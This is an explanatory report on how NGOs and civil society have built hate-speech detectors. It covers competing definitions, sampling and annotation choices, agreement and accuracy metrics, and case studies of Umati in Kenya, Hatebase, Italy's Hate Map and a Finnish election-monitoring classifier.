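# Hate-speech detection built with NGOs and civil society: precedents, design choices and limits

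## What a hate-speech detector does and what an NGO can contribute

A hate-speech detector is a computer program that flags online posts that may be hateful. The simplest kind searches for terms from a lexicon, a list of words and phrases that often appear in hateful posts. Most newer ones are classifiers, models that assign a post to a category such as "hateful" or "harmless", usually based on examples that people have labelled. Social media companies use detectors to decide which posts to hide or remove. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) usually want them for other purposes, such as counting attacks on a minority, spotting signs of trouble before an election, or finding posts to report to a platform. Since about 2012, some NGOs have worked with universities, software firms and volunteers to build their own detectors.

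Much of what a hate-speech detector finds depends on how people define hate speech, choose and label the examples, and decide how many mistakes to tolerate. These choices have little to do with software. Engineers can make them alone, but an NGO that works with the people hate speech targets may be better placed to make some of them.

### One post under four definitions

Broadly, hate speech is speech that attacks or demeans people because of a group identity such as ethnicity, religion or gender. Institutions differ widely on what this covers. Suppose somebody posts "I don't like Orvans", where Orvans are an invented ethnic minority.

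This post would almost certainly not be a crime. Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred, but only where it incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Faith4Rights' *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022) explains the test for applying the article, which comes from the Rabat Plan of Action, a 2012 UN document. A court has to consider the context, the speaker's standing, the intent, the content and form of the statement, its reach, and the likelihood of harm, and the statement is a crime only if it meets all six parts. Incitement here means creating an imminent risk to the group, which a bare expression of dislike does not do.

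The United Nations uses a much wider working definition in its 2019 Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech, which covers communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. The post about Orvans plausibly fits, though one could argue that expressing dislike is not in itself pejorative.

Platforms write their own rules and change them. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, prohibits direct attacks on people based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity. An older version listed "I don't like" and "I don't care for" among its banned phrases, so the post broke the rules. Meta relaxed the policy in January 2025 (The Intercept, 2025). The policy no longer lists those phrases, so the same post would probably stay up now.

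The fourth definition, dangerous speech, is based on consequences and covers any expression that can raise the risk that its audience will condone or commit violence against another group. Susan Benesch coined the term and founded the Dangerous Speech Project, which stresses that the category only partly overlaps with hate speech. Much hateful speech moves nobody to violence, while a false warning that the neighbours are planning an attack may express no hatred and still persuade people to strike first. The project's practical guide asks analysts to weigh the message, audience, context, speaker and medium, and it treats inflammatory content and a susceptible audience as essential. "I don't like Orvans" does not qualify because it is not inflammatory. The guide also rules out any list of dangerous words, because the same words can be inflammatory in one setting and benign in another. This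 is a problem for automated detection, since a classifier that gets only the text of a post has information on just one of the five elements.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 of these definitions, including the UN's, into 14 reusable building blocks. Nearly all the definitions name a form of communication, a target and some problematic content, but they differ on matters such as implicit hate, exceptions and likely consequences. *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) uses a shorter list of questions that an NGO could settle in a meeting: which groups can be targets, whether dominant groups count, whether a stereotype is enough or the post must contain a slur or explicitly mention the group, and whether it must incite hatred, discrimination or violence. An organisation that documents everyday discrimination might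 want the post about Orvans in its data, while one that warns of coming violence would be overwhelmed by such posts.

### Sampling, guidelines and annotation

Developers building a classifier first need to collect posts for people to label. Hateful posts are usually rare, so a random sample would waste most of the labelling effort, and developers search for them instead. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveys 135 datasets of hateful, abusive or offensive language in 36 languages. Of these, 73 used keyword searches to find posts, 26 drew on pages that attract abuse, and 25 followed particular users. Keyword searches find what developers already know to look for, so they can miss antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often use coded language and contain no slurs. An NGO can influence which words, accounts, dialects and months the search covers. These choices are hard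 to correct later because the classifier gets no examples of the hate that the search missed.

Next, somebody turns the definition into annotation guidelines, the written instructions for the people who label. Of the 135 datasets in the survey, 23 (17%) had no definition, 71 (53%) used a borrowed one, and 41 (30%) stated their own. Borrowing a definition saves work, but it also means accepting somebody else's answers to the questions above. Wang and colleagues argue that no definition can be complete, so developers should fit theirs to a purpose and document the value judgments in it. An earlier survey, by Poletto and colleagues in 2021, recommended shared frameworks and benchmarks. A common definition makes the results of two projects easier to compare than tailored ones do, but both projects may then be measuring something that neither needs.

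The guidelines also determine whose judgment the labels express. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply one fixed definition and set aside their own opinions, from descriptive labelling, in which they record their own judgment and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. If a project doesn't deliberately choose one, its labels represent neither a consistent rule nor an identifiable population. An NGO that wants a detector to apply its definition needs prescriptive labels, but it can first use descriptive labelling to find out what members of a community consider hateful, then write the definition.

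Annotation is the labelling itself, and its quality is usually expressed as annotator agreement. Raw agreement flatters, because two people who call most posts harmless will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Take 100 posts on which two annotators both mark 15 hateful and 70 harmless, and split on the other 15: the first annotator alone marks 10 hateful, the second alone marks 5. They agree on 85 posts, or 0.85. The first has called 25 posts hateful and the second 20, so two people labelling blindly at those rates would agree on "hateful" with probability 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 and on "harmless" with probability 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, which makes 0.65 by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the annotators covered:

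kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

Zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. The 0.85 also doesn't show that the annotators agreed on only half of the 30 posts that at least one of them thought hateful.

Röttger and colleagues used such measures to show how much guidelines matter. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The descriptive group, asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, agreed 74% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's for more than two people) of 0.20. The prescriptive group, which had detailed guidelines, reached 94% and 0.78. A control group, given the prescriptive question and only a short definition, scored 73% and 0.15, no better than the people giving their own opinions. A one-sentence definition from an NGO's mission statement is therefore not enough to instruct annotators.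 Detailed guidelines don't guarantee agreement either. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites work on German posts that found low agreement despite them.

There is less agreement on who should label the data. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, argues that annotators who share the targets' experience are valuable when the labels should reflect different views, but that outsiders are enough when a precise codebook leaves little to judgment. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group in both cases, since every guideline has gaps and annotators fill them with their own assumptions. Their advice seems safer for an NGO, because a codebook can only cover the allusions its writers know, and in a cyberbullying study that Bhandari cites, outsiders were less likely to notice implicit references. More than half of the datasets in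 Wang and colleagues' survey (78) give no information on who the annotators were.

To settle disagreements between annotators, 48 of the surveyed datasets take a majority vote, 27 bring in an additional annotator, 9 discard the disputed posts, and only 8 hold a meeting to discuss them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the effect of majority voting on HateXplain, a well-known dataset of 20,148 posts with three annotators each. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Where they split between "hateful" and "offensive", they had often highlighted the same words as their reason, which suggests different thresholds more than careless reading. A classifier trained on the majority labels was right on about 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since the correct label for a disputed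 post was itself decided by a two-to-one vote. Still, two training methods meant to preserve minority views did not close the gap, and the paper proposes better annotation as the remedy. The evidence covers one dataset and one family of models.

An NGO can insist that annotators meet to discuss their disagreements. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes consultation among annotators as an underused way of finding out why they disagree. Such a discussion can lead to a new line in the guidelines, for example on how to label an ambiguous proverb. Only ten datasets in the survey explicitly report refining their guidelines this way.

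### Training, thresholds and errors

Today developers mostly train a detector by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on the labelled posts. They can also skip the labelled examples and put the written definition into a prompt for a general-purpose model. Melis and colleagues tried this with three small open models on three English datasets. The wording of the definition changed the results, but no kind of definition was best across models. An NGO that writes a careful definition into a prompt still has to check the model's output.

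Fine-tuned models need the same check. Khurana and colleagues fine-tuned models on six widely used English datasets and tested them on simple sentences written for the purpose, each matching some part of a definition. The models scored much lower on these than on the datasets' own test posts. Those trained on one corpus missed many attacks on target groups that the corpus's definition explicitly covered. An NGO has little influence over the mathematics of training, but it can supply test posts that follow from its definition and keep them from the developers until the end.

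A trained classifier usually scores each post and flags it if the score is above a threshold the developers choose. The table shows an invented test on 200 posts.

| Annotators' label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

In a sample of 200 posts, 40 of them hateful, a classifier might flag 50 posts, of which 30 are hateful. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is 30 of 50, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of hateful posts that it flags, is 30 of 40, or 0.75. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless posts that it flags, is 20 of 160, or 0.125. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of hateful posts in the stream, so it usually falls when a detector moves from a test set with many hateful posts to ordinary traffic, where they are rarer.

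F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum. The hateful category has an F1 of 0.67. For the harmless category, precision is 140 of 150 and recall is 140 of 160, so its F1 is 0.90. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, about 0.78, and gives the rare category as much weight as the common one. A classifier that flagged nothing would be right on 160 of the 200 posts, an accuracy of 0.80, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

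Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Whether false alarms or missed posts are worse depends on the work, and the people who do the work know best. Staff who read every flagged post before acting may accept many false alarms to miss fewer hateful posts, but they should not do so if flagged posts go straight into complaints against named users. A high score also does not mean that a case is clear. In the HateXplain experiment, the classifier trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71 when it misclassified posts on which annotators were split between hateful and offensive.

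The last decision is what to do when the detector flags a post. The flag can lead to a human review, a report to the platform, a warning to local mediators, or counter-speech, which means replying to dispute the post instead of removing it. Flags can also be counted for statistics, but the raw count then needs correcting for the classifier's errors.

### Five roles for an NGO

An NGO can help define what a detector looks for, label its data, test it, use it or own it, and each role involves a different amount of work and control.

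Defining hate speech takes little labour and shapes every later step. Röttger and colleagues point out that prescriptive guidelines also make the chosen belief visible, so outsiders can read it and object. But an organisation in this role can write an excellent definition and never learn that the model does not follow it.

Labelling takes far more hours, and the work is unpleasant. Muhumuza and colleagues want annotators to include members of targeted communities, provided they are properly paid, take part voluntarily with clear warnings, and have mental-health support. Only nine of the papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed discuss the well-being of the people involved. A handful of annotators also cannot represent a whole community. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), on slurs and their reclaimed uses, argues that merging the labels of group members hides real differences among them.

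An organisation that does not want to build a detector can test one made by others. Its staff can write posts that the detector should flag and harmless posts that it should not, then check the results. When staff use a detector, they read its output and add context that the text lacks, such as who is speaking, who the audience is, and any recent local events.

Ownership means controlling the labelled posts, the guidelines and the model, with the right to change them. Without it, an NGO may label thousands of posts and still depend on a university or a firm to correct a mistake or add a new slur. An NGO that has ownership must pay for servers, guard a collection of attacks on its own community, and decide whether to release that collection. Some dataset creators in the survey refuse to release theirs for fear of misuse.

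## Word lists and human monitors from 2012

Before NGOs trained classifiers, they paid people to read posts and find hateful ones, or searched for words from a lexicon. The Kenyan project Umati started with human readers and later tried to automate their work. Hatebase, run from Canada, started as a list that anyone could extend. In Italy, the rights group Vox and several universities searched Twitter for 76 insults and used software to judge the context of each match.

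### Umati: reading Kenya's internet by hand

The violence after Kenya's 2007 election killed more than 1,200 people and displaced more than 600,000, and hate speech seemed to have played a part. A 2008 law made it an offence to stir up ethnic hatred but did not cover religion or gender. The 2010 constitution denied protection to hate speech without defining it. Before the next general election, in March 2013, two Nairobi organisations started Umati (Swahili for "crowd"). They were Ushahidi, which builds software for citizen reporting, and iHub Research, part of a technology hub. They wanted to spot speech that might lead to violence and counter it without prosecuting anyone.

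Monitoring began in September 2012 with five people, according to iHub's *Umati* (2013). Four came from Kenya's largest ethnic groups and read Kikuyu, Luhya, Kalenjin and Luo. The fifth covered Swahili and Sheng, a slang that mixes Swahili and English, and a Somali monitor joined in February 2013. They spent eight hours a day going through blogs, forums, news sites, Facebook pages and Twitter timelines and translating what they found into English.

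A monitor kept a statement only if it attacked a group, or a person as a member of a group. The statement also had to call for harm, from discrimination up to killing, or contain one of three hallmarks that Susan Benesch had found in speech before past violence: comparing people with animals or vermin, warning that another group is about to attack, or suggesting that outsiders are spoiling the purity of one's own group. The condition about groups excluded ordinary political abuse. The team published a comment calling a presidential candidate an ageing baboon as an example of what did not count. In an exploratory survey in May 2013, however, Kenyans described personal insults and negative comments about politicians as hate speech.

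For each statement, the monitor then filled in a form of 17 questions based on Benesch's five elements of dangerous speech. It asked who was speaking, in what language, who was likely to act, and whether the text used a proverb or coded language. Two scores from 1 to 3 decided the category. One was the speaker's influence over the audience and the other was how inflammatory the content was. iHub's *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015) gives the rules for the second score. A call to discriminate scored 1 or 2, a call to riot or loot scored 2 or 3, and a call to evict, beat or kill always scored 3. The warning of an attack and the suggestion of lost purity also scored 3. The scores combine as follows:

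| Content | Little influence | Some influence | A lot of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (barely inflammatory) | Offensive | Offensive | Moderately dangerous |
| 2 | Moderately dangerous | Moderately dangerous | Extremely dangerous |
| 3 (extremely inflammatory) | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous |

A flowchart in the same publication swaps the two scores, so a call to kill from someone with little influence would count as only moderately dangerous. Anyone copying the method would have to choose between the two versions, and the choice matters because most of the dangerous speech came from people commenting under a name or pseudonym.

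Okune, Mak'Anyengo and colleagues (2018), in *Umati*, count more than 6,600 incidents in the first phase and call this the largest database of hate speech from one country at the time. iHub reported over 7,000 in 2015, and *Too Little Action on Hate Speech?* gives 5,683 posts between October 2012 and May 2013. Different start dates or later data cleaning might account for the gap. The totals also depended on how many hours people spent reading, and they rose when the project added a weekend team. Even with the weekend work excluded, the number of statements doubled in March 2013, the month of the election, according to HumanIPO's *Kenya* (2013). The rise therefore looks real, but the totals do not measure how much hate speech there was on the Kenyan internet.

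About one statement in four called for killing, beating or evicting people, yet the election was mostly peaceful. iHub concluded that online hate speech alone is not a reliable warning of violence, though it can reveal existing tensions. The monitors found 90% of the statements on Facebook and only 3% on Twitter. The project's leader, Kagonya Awori, attributed part of the difference to a habit among Kenyans on Twitter of publicly ridiculing offenders until they retracted the post or closed their accounts. This is an early observation of counter-speech, but iHub also names other causes, and their effects cannot be separated using a count of collected posts.

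Umati forwarded extremely dangerous statements and calls for help to Uchaguzi, an election-reporting platform built by Ushahidi. It also ran public events on how to recognise and answer dangerous speech. iHub insisted that the project was not a policing body. But ITWeb Africa, citing Crandall of iHub, reported in *Kenya's online hate speech 'spiked' before March elections* (2013) that Umati passed potentially harmful speech to the police or to the National Cohesion and Integration Commission, the state body responsible for hate speech cases. The team also commented on a draft communication policy at the government's invitation. Okune and colleagues believe that Umati helped bring about a task force on the hate speech law, but they say they could not prove it.

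Reading by hand was slow and hard on the monitors. Each one used four or five applications to save a single statement, and every new recruit needed training, a desk and a computer. iHub offered free counselling, extra leave and other kinds of work to keep up morale, but still had to replace or retrain monitors after three to five months. Monitors also made mistakes on the form, such as filing calls to forcefully evict people as merely "offensive" when the rules put every such call in the highest category, so the team had to go through the data again.

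In July 2013 the project began to automate the work. Two years later, software was continuously collecting posts from Facebook, Twitter and the commenting service Disqus, and an outside program was tracking the general mood around events. A filter that searched for discriminatory words, in effect a lexicon, was unfinished. The tool meant to fill in the form could only mark Twitter posts as true or false. The sorting tool was also incomplete, although the table above is easy to program. Scoring was the hard part to automate. iHub expected software to record the date, place and speaker's name, but it left the hallmarks and the social and historical context to people. Its example was a statement that discriminates without harsh words, which only someone who knows the country may recognise.

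The MacArthur Foundation funded the work until December 2015, when iHub hoped to have finished the tool. By then a Nigerian peacebuilding organisation, CITAD, was running its own version, and others had adopted the method to follow Ethiopia's 2015 elections. The source code was public, but only researchers who accepted an honour code could use the data. iHub Research lasted until 2017. Umati seems to have left others a usable written method more than a working tool.

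### Hatebase: a dictionary that anyone could extend

The Sentinel Project, a Canadian group that works to prevent genocide, launched Hatebase, a list of hateful terms, in April 2013. The idea was that a rise in hateful language might give early warning of atrocities. Its coordinator, Raashi Saxena, said in an interview for the Internet Health Report (2022) that anyone could add to the list without being an expert. Contributors entered a term with its context, marked whether it concerned ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or class, could cite a source, and rated how offensive it was. The ratings mattered because a word can be an insult in one region and harmless in another.

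A second kind of entry, the "sighting", recorded a use of a term at a known time and place. Users logged sightings themselves at first. Within months the organisation was also collecting them from Twitter automatically, as The Sentinel Project's *Meet Hatebrain, the automated social media monitoring engine* (2013) describes. A program called HateBot searched for listed terms and tried to locate each author, mostly from the place named in the user's profile. HateBrain then applied rules in three steps:

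1. It deleted tweets in which a phrase such as "define" or "spell" came before the term, since the author was probably discussing the word.
2. It accepted terms that are always insults, or always insults in a certain country, such as "bogan" in Australia.
3. It looked for signs of an attack, such as "idiot", "go back" or "you're a" near the term. It also checked how often moderators had accepted the term before, and whether the author had used hate speech before.

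The check on authors made a second flag likelier for anyone the system had flagged once, even by mistake.

HateBot could locate 42% of the tweets, and HateBrain could classify 37% of those, so the system handled about 15% without help and human moderators had to judge the rest. With about 7,500 matching tweets arriving each day, the system still produced some 750 sightings daily. The rules worked best in English, and the organisation asked for volunteers to improve those for other languages.

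At this stage a sighting did not have to be hostile. If an Irish person affectionately called an Irish friend a "bog trotter", the tweet counted, because it indicated that people around the speaker tolerated the word. By 2022 the rule had changed. The Sentinel Project's *Hatebase* (2022) states that "hate is defined by intent, not by vocabulary" and excludes friendly uses from sightings, though it admits that the rules could only infer intent indirectly. Anyone comparing sightings from different years would need to know about this change.

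The list became widely known. CBC News' *Who determines what's hate?* describes more than 3,600 terms in 97 languages. The Sentinel Project's 2022 figures are 2,300 terms and 1,200 root words, probably because variants were counted differently. Non-profit groups could use the list for free, companies such as TikTok paid for a licence, and Saxena counted relationships with about 350 universities. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association worried that companies would use the data to shut out some points of view. Hatebase let its clients decide what to do with posts containing a listed word.

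The best-known test of the list came from academics who wanted training data. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues searched Twitter for Hatebase terms, found 33,458 people who had used them, and downloaded these users' 85.4 million tweets. They then drew a random sample of about 25,000 from the tweets that contained a listed term. At least three paid online workers labelled each sampled tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The researchers told them that a word, however offensive, did not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

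Only 5% of the tweets were judged hateful by most of the workers who rated them, and 1.3% by all of them. Another 76% were judged offensive but not hateful, and about 17% neither. The last group included tweets that matched only because the list contained "charlie" and "bird". Used as a detector, the raw list would have had a precision of about 0.05.

The 5% figure depends on how the study separated hate speech from merely offensive language. The workers tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist ones as merely offensive, so counting sexist abuse as hate speech would give a higher share. The figure also doesn't measure the accuracy of Hatebase's own system, which applied rules and human review after the match. But it does apply to anyone who downloads a word list and counts the matches, and a project that did so would exaggerate the problem it was trying to document.

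Davidson and colleagues also trained a classifier on the labelled tweets. Its average F1 was 0.90, but for hate speech alone its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. It missed hateful tweets that contained no slurs, including one saying that people who are not Anglo-Saxon Protestants have no right to be alive in the United States. Every tweet in the sample contained a listed term, so the researchers could not estimate how much hate speech the list had missed.

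The Sentinel Project then built a neural network to replace HateBrain, with support from Canada's International Development Research Centre. The team trained it on about 45,000 posts, half hateful and half normal. It worked best on correctly spelled sentences of more than 100 characters and had trouble with messages under 20, although short insults are common on social media. It sometimes classified the singular and plural of the same noun differently, and the developers could only guess why. They called its accuracy reasonably high but gave no precision or recall, and a test on half-hateful data would have overstated its precision in real use.

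The team concluded that most humanitarian organisations do not have the skills to build such a model, or enough labelled data. A model becomes less suitable as slang changes, so staff have to retrain it, and it can fail on text from another region even in the same language. The team recommended using machine learning to pick out posts for people to read, but advised against relying on it for decisions about health or security. In the project's final technical report, *Hatebase*, Tuckwood and Boyd (2022) add that the team had faced disruptive world events as well as technical problems.

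The Sentinel Project retired Hatebase in 2022, saying that it wanted to focus on other initiatives. It deleted the user data and shut down the API that other programs had used to query the list. According to the retirement notice, the website will stay online "for the time being" as a browsable archive. Copies of the list survive elsewhere, including a shorter version that Davidson and colleagues published with their code, but the volunteers can no longer correct the entries.

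### The Italian Hate Map

The Italian project built on work in the United States, where researchers at Humboldt State University had mapped tweets containing ten abusive words. *Mapping Twitter hate speech towards social and sexual minorities* (2020) describes how the Italian team extended that list to cover six groups: women, gay and lesbian people, immigrants, Muslims, Jews and disabled people. The team read eight major newspapers' coverage of these groups from August 2015 to February 2016. They also ran an online survey in which 935 people named five negative terms for each group. The final list had 76 terms, plus alternative spellings.

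The survey is a cheap way to find out which insults people know. But most respondents were in their twenties and were recruited through websites and university noticeboards, so the survey could have missed older or regional insults. People can also know an insult without having had it aimed at them, and the survey did not specifically seek out members of the six groups.

The team collected every tweet containing a listed term over seven months and then tried to remove the harmless ones. The paper follows three tweets that contain *nano*, Italian for "midget". The first thanks Apple for an iPod Nano. A program that links words to Wikipedia entries recognised the product and removed the tweet. The second celebrates a goal by Sebastian Giovinco, a short footballer. A sentiment classifier, trained on labelled tweets to tell positive from negative messages, removed it as positive. The third uses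 the word to mock the politician Renato Brunetta, saying that if he dislikes a budget law, the law must be excellent. The classifier labelled this tweet negative, so it went on the map.

An earlier version of the project also scored sentiment with a list, adding up the values of positive and negative words. It rated the Brunetta tweet neutral because "sucks" and "excellent" cancelled each other out. The trained classifier correctly labelled the tweet negative, but a negative tweet containing a listed word is not necessarily an attack on a group, which is what the map was meant to show. Umati's monitors would have discarded the Brunetta tweet as an insult to one politician, while the Italian project counted it as hate against disabled people.

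Of 2,659,879 tweets, 412,716 remained after filtering. The table gives the paper's counts, with the shares calculated from them.

| Target group | Tweets with a listed term | Remaining as negative | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,007,540 | 284,634 | 28% |
| Immigrants | 105,727 | 38,100 | 36% |
| Gay and lesbian people | 67,950 | 35,207 | 52% |
| Muslims | 1,014,693 | 22,435 | 2% |
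| Jews | 86,102 | 6,754 | 8% |
| Disabled people | 377,867 | 25,586 | 7% |
| Total | 2,659,879 | 412,716 | 16% |

The share for Muslims is only 2%, presumably because the example terms for that group include "kebab" and "bomber", and many of the million tweets were about food. The shares are not precision figures, because the researchers assumed that every tweet that passed both filters was intolerant and did not check a sample by hand.

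To map the tweets, the team used the places named in user profiles, because only about 0.5% of tweets carried coordinates. This gave locations for 117,587 negative tweets. The team then divided each area's count by the total number of tweets from that area, so that big cities did not stand out just because of their size. The map was meant to help local campaigns choose their themes. The paper reports 7,465 located negative tweets about Jews, which must be wrong because it counts only 6,754 negative tweets about Jews in total. The row for Muslims also has 7,465, which suggests a copying error.

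Vox and the University of Milan have continued the project as the *Mappa dell'Intolleranza* (Map of Intolerance). Its ninth edition, from April 2026, covers two million posts written on X, formerly Twitter, between January and November 2025. A language model now classifies the posts, and researchers regularly review its output and label a sample by hand. The model may be better than the old filters at recognising jokes, but the posts still come from keyword searches, and it cannot classify any that those searches miss.

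The model classed 56% of the posts as negative, against 57% the year before. The share of negative posts that target women fell from 50% to 37%, while the antisemitic share rose from 27% to 29%. In *Mappa dell'Intolleranza 9*, Vox – Osservatorio Italiano sui Diritti argues that misogyny has not declined but become normal, because sexist words have turned into general insults. The raw counts are consistent with no decline, since the collection grew by 35% and both years contain a little over 400,000 negative posts about women. But the size of the collection depends on the searches and the sampling, so this is weak evidence about Italy. Vox also treats general insults inconsistently, taking them as a sign of normalised hatred in the case of women but using them to explain why 85% of posts on disability count as hate speech, since medical terms are used as insults for anybody.

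The project now depends on an outside agency, The Fool, to extract its data. Vox writes that X's increasingly restrictive policies would otherwise have prevented the ninth edition from appearing. The Fool also studied how hostile posts spread and found that a few accounts attract a disproportionate share of the reactions. Vox takes this as a sign of coordination, although popular accounts attract most of the reactions on any topic.

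### Why lists fail and why people still use them

Suppose people in one town call Orvans, the invented minority, "magpies", and an NGO adds the word to its list. The search now returns posts by birdwatchers, by Orvans teasing each other, and by an Orvan complaining that a stranger called her a magpie. It misses "Orvans should go back where they came from", which contains no insulting word, and "m4gpie", a misspelling meant to avoid the search. The NGO can add "go back" and "m4gpie", but "go back" will also match posts by people planning a holiday.

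Real lists fail in the same ways. Hatebase added "ghey", a deliberate misspelling of "gay", only after people had begun using it, and a former skinhead recruiter told CBC News that anyone tracking such groups is "always playing catch-up". The Italian researchers acknowledge that they could not find hateful tweets that contained no listed term. Kenyan monitors had to watch for proverbs made up entirely of harmless words, such as the one about a rotten apple spoiling the sack. Hatebase's own *FAQs* include the question of how useful a vocabulary can be when hate speech has more to do with context.

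Davidson and colleagues advise anyone who must use a word list to choose a short, precise one over a long one that catches more. If only 5% of a list's matches were hateful, staff who checked every match would read about 20 posts to find one hateful one, so most of the work in using such a list would be checking matches.

Still, matching words needs no training data, and a volunteer can learn to do it in an afternoon. The Sentinel Project chose accessible tools for its neural network but concluded that most organisations could not do the work. It considered 45,000 labelled posts a small dataset. The Italian team got its 76 terms from newspapers and a survey.

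People can also inspect a list. When the neural network treated a singular and its plural differently, the developers could not trace the cause. If a lexicon flags a post about a bird, anyone can find the entry and delete it, and communities can see which words are included and object to them. Seeing the list also helps people who want to avoid its words, though they seem able to do so anyway.

Anyone who speaks a language can add words to a list in that language. Hatebase collected terms in more than 90 languages this way, many more than a small team could have covered with trained models at the time. But this works only while somebody reviews the contributions and removes words whose meaning has changed.

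The Italian researchers proposed using their 76 terms only to collect tweets, which people would then label as intolerant or not, so that a program could learn from the labels. They expected this to take a huge effort.

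## The first trained classifiers in Finland and at Amnesty, 2017 to 2018

Before the Italian researchers made their proposal in 2020, two other groups had trained classifiers on thousands of hand-labelled posts, a method called supervised learning. In Finland, NGOs, academics, a software company and a state official looked for hate speech by candidates in the April 2017 municipal elections. In 2018, Amnesty International recruited thousands of volunteers to label tweets about women in politics and journalism.

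### The Finnish election project

The NGO Open Knowledge Finland started the project with no budget and, according to Futurice's *Hate speech detection*, asked Futurice, a software company, to build a prototype for free. The Finnish League for Human Rights, researchers from three universities and the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman also took part. The ombudsman is a state official whose staff includes discrimination lawyers, and the team agreed that these lawyers would make the final decision on any post the software found.

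Finnish law does not define hate speech. The team borrowed a definition from the Council of Europe, which covers expression that spreads, encourages or defends hatred rooted in intolerance, such as racism, xenophobia or antisemitism. This includes much that is legal. People rated each training message from 0 to 3:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Neutral |
| 1 | Normal discussion with a critical tone |
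| 2 | Disturbing, angry speech |
| 3 | Clear hate speech |

A message at level 3 might call for violence or discrimination, threaten somebody, attack people's dignity because of who they are, or show contempt for them. Crude abuse of a politician did not qualify by itself. One message abusing a politician reached level 3 because its author also applied the insult to 90% of people in the countryside.

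Four people, none of them yet an expert on hate speech, rated batches of 100 messages and discussed every disagreement before trying again. They took almost six hours to reach a Cohen's kappa above 0.7, then divided up the remaining messages. Some disagreements came from gaps in knowledge. For example, one rater did not know "yön Timo" ("Timo of the night"), a slur for dark-skinned people, and thought it referred to a particular man. Later projects recruited annotators from targeted communities partly to avoid such gaps.

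The researchers still chose many of the examples with a word list, which Finland's Police University College had compiled to find hate crimes in police reports. They used it to search Facebook discussions for words about minorities. They also added messages from a large discussion forum, including 100 that contained insults for supporters of the nationalist Finns Party or for their left-wing opponents, because they expected critics to complain that the project protected only minorities.

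### Choosing a classifier

To train a classifier, the team counted messages rated level 3 as hate speech and messages with any of the other three ratings as not hate speech. It then compared two ways of turning a message into numbers. A "bag of words" counts the words in a message, giving more weight to rare ones and ignoring their order. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. The team averaged these lists across each message. It tested both methods with four standard learning algorithms. The scores below are for the hate speech category.

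| Text representation | Algorithm | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Bag of words | Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Bag of words | Multinomial naive Bayes | none flagged | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Bag of words | Random forest | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Embeddings | Support vector machine | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
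| Embeddings | Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings | Multinomial naive Bayes | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Embeddings | Random forest | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen hateful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team chose the classifier in the first row because it wanted to rank each day's posts and have people read from the top. Two other combinations had a better F1. The scores correspond to a test on 305 messages, 86 of them hateful. The chosen classifier flagged 34 messages, of which 27 were hateful, so as a yes-or-no filter it would have missed more than two thirds of the hateful messages.

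### 205 flags and one police report

More than 33,000 people stood for election. The team found candidates' social media accounts through a voting advice service run by the public broadcaster Yle, and could follow 6,400 Facebook pages and 1,308 Twitter profiles. Aalto University's *Internet researchers harnessed the power of algorithm to find hate speech* notes that the project did not cover personal Facebook profiles, so it missed candidates who campaigned from them.

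Every day for a month, the software downloaded the previous day's posts, scored them and put them in a spreadsheet. The ombudsman's staff rated posts on the scale from 0 to 3, and the team retrained the classifier on their ratings.

The classifier marked 205 of the 26,618 posts as hate speech. The lawyers found five that required action and 43 that came close. Even if the classifier had flagged all 48, only 2% of its flags would have been correct, or 23% counting the close cases, compared with 79% in the test.

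Most of the fall was predictable because hateful messages were much rarer in the campaign. They made up 28% of the test set but, on the lawyers' looser count, only about 0.2% of the campaign posts. In the test, the classifier wrongly flagged 7 of 219 harmless messages, or 3.2%. At that rate it would have raised about 850 false alarms during the campaign, but it raised fewer. Retraining probably helped, and many campaign posts were presumably easy to recognise as harmless. Other differences may have contributed to the fall. The lawyers were stricter than the people who had labelled the training data, and the training messages came from ordinary citizens, who write differently from candidates.

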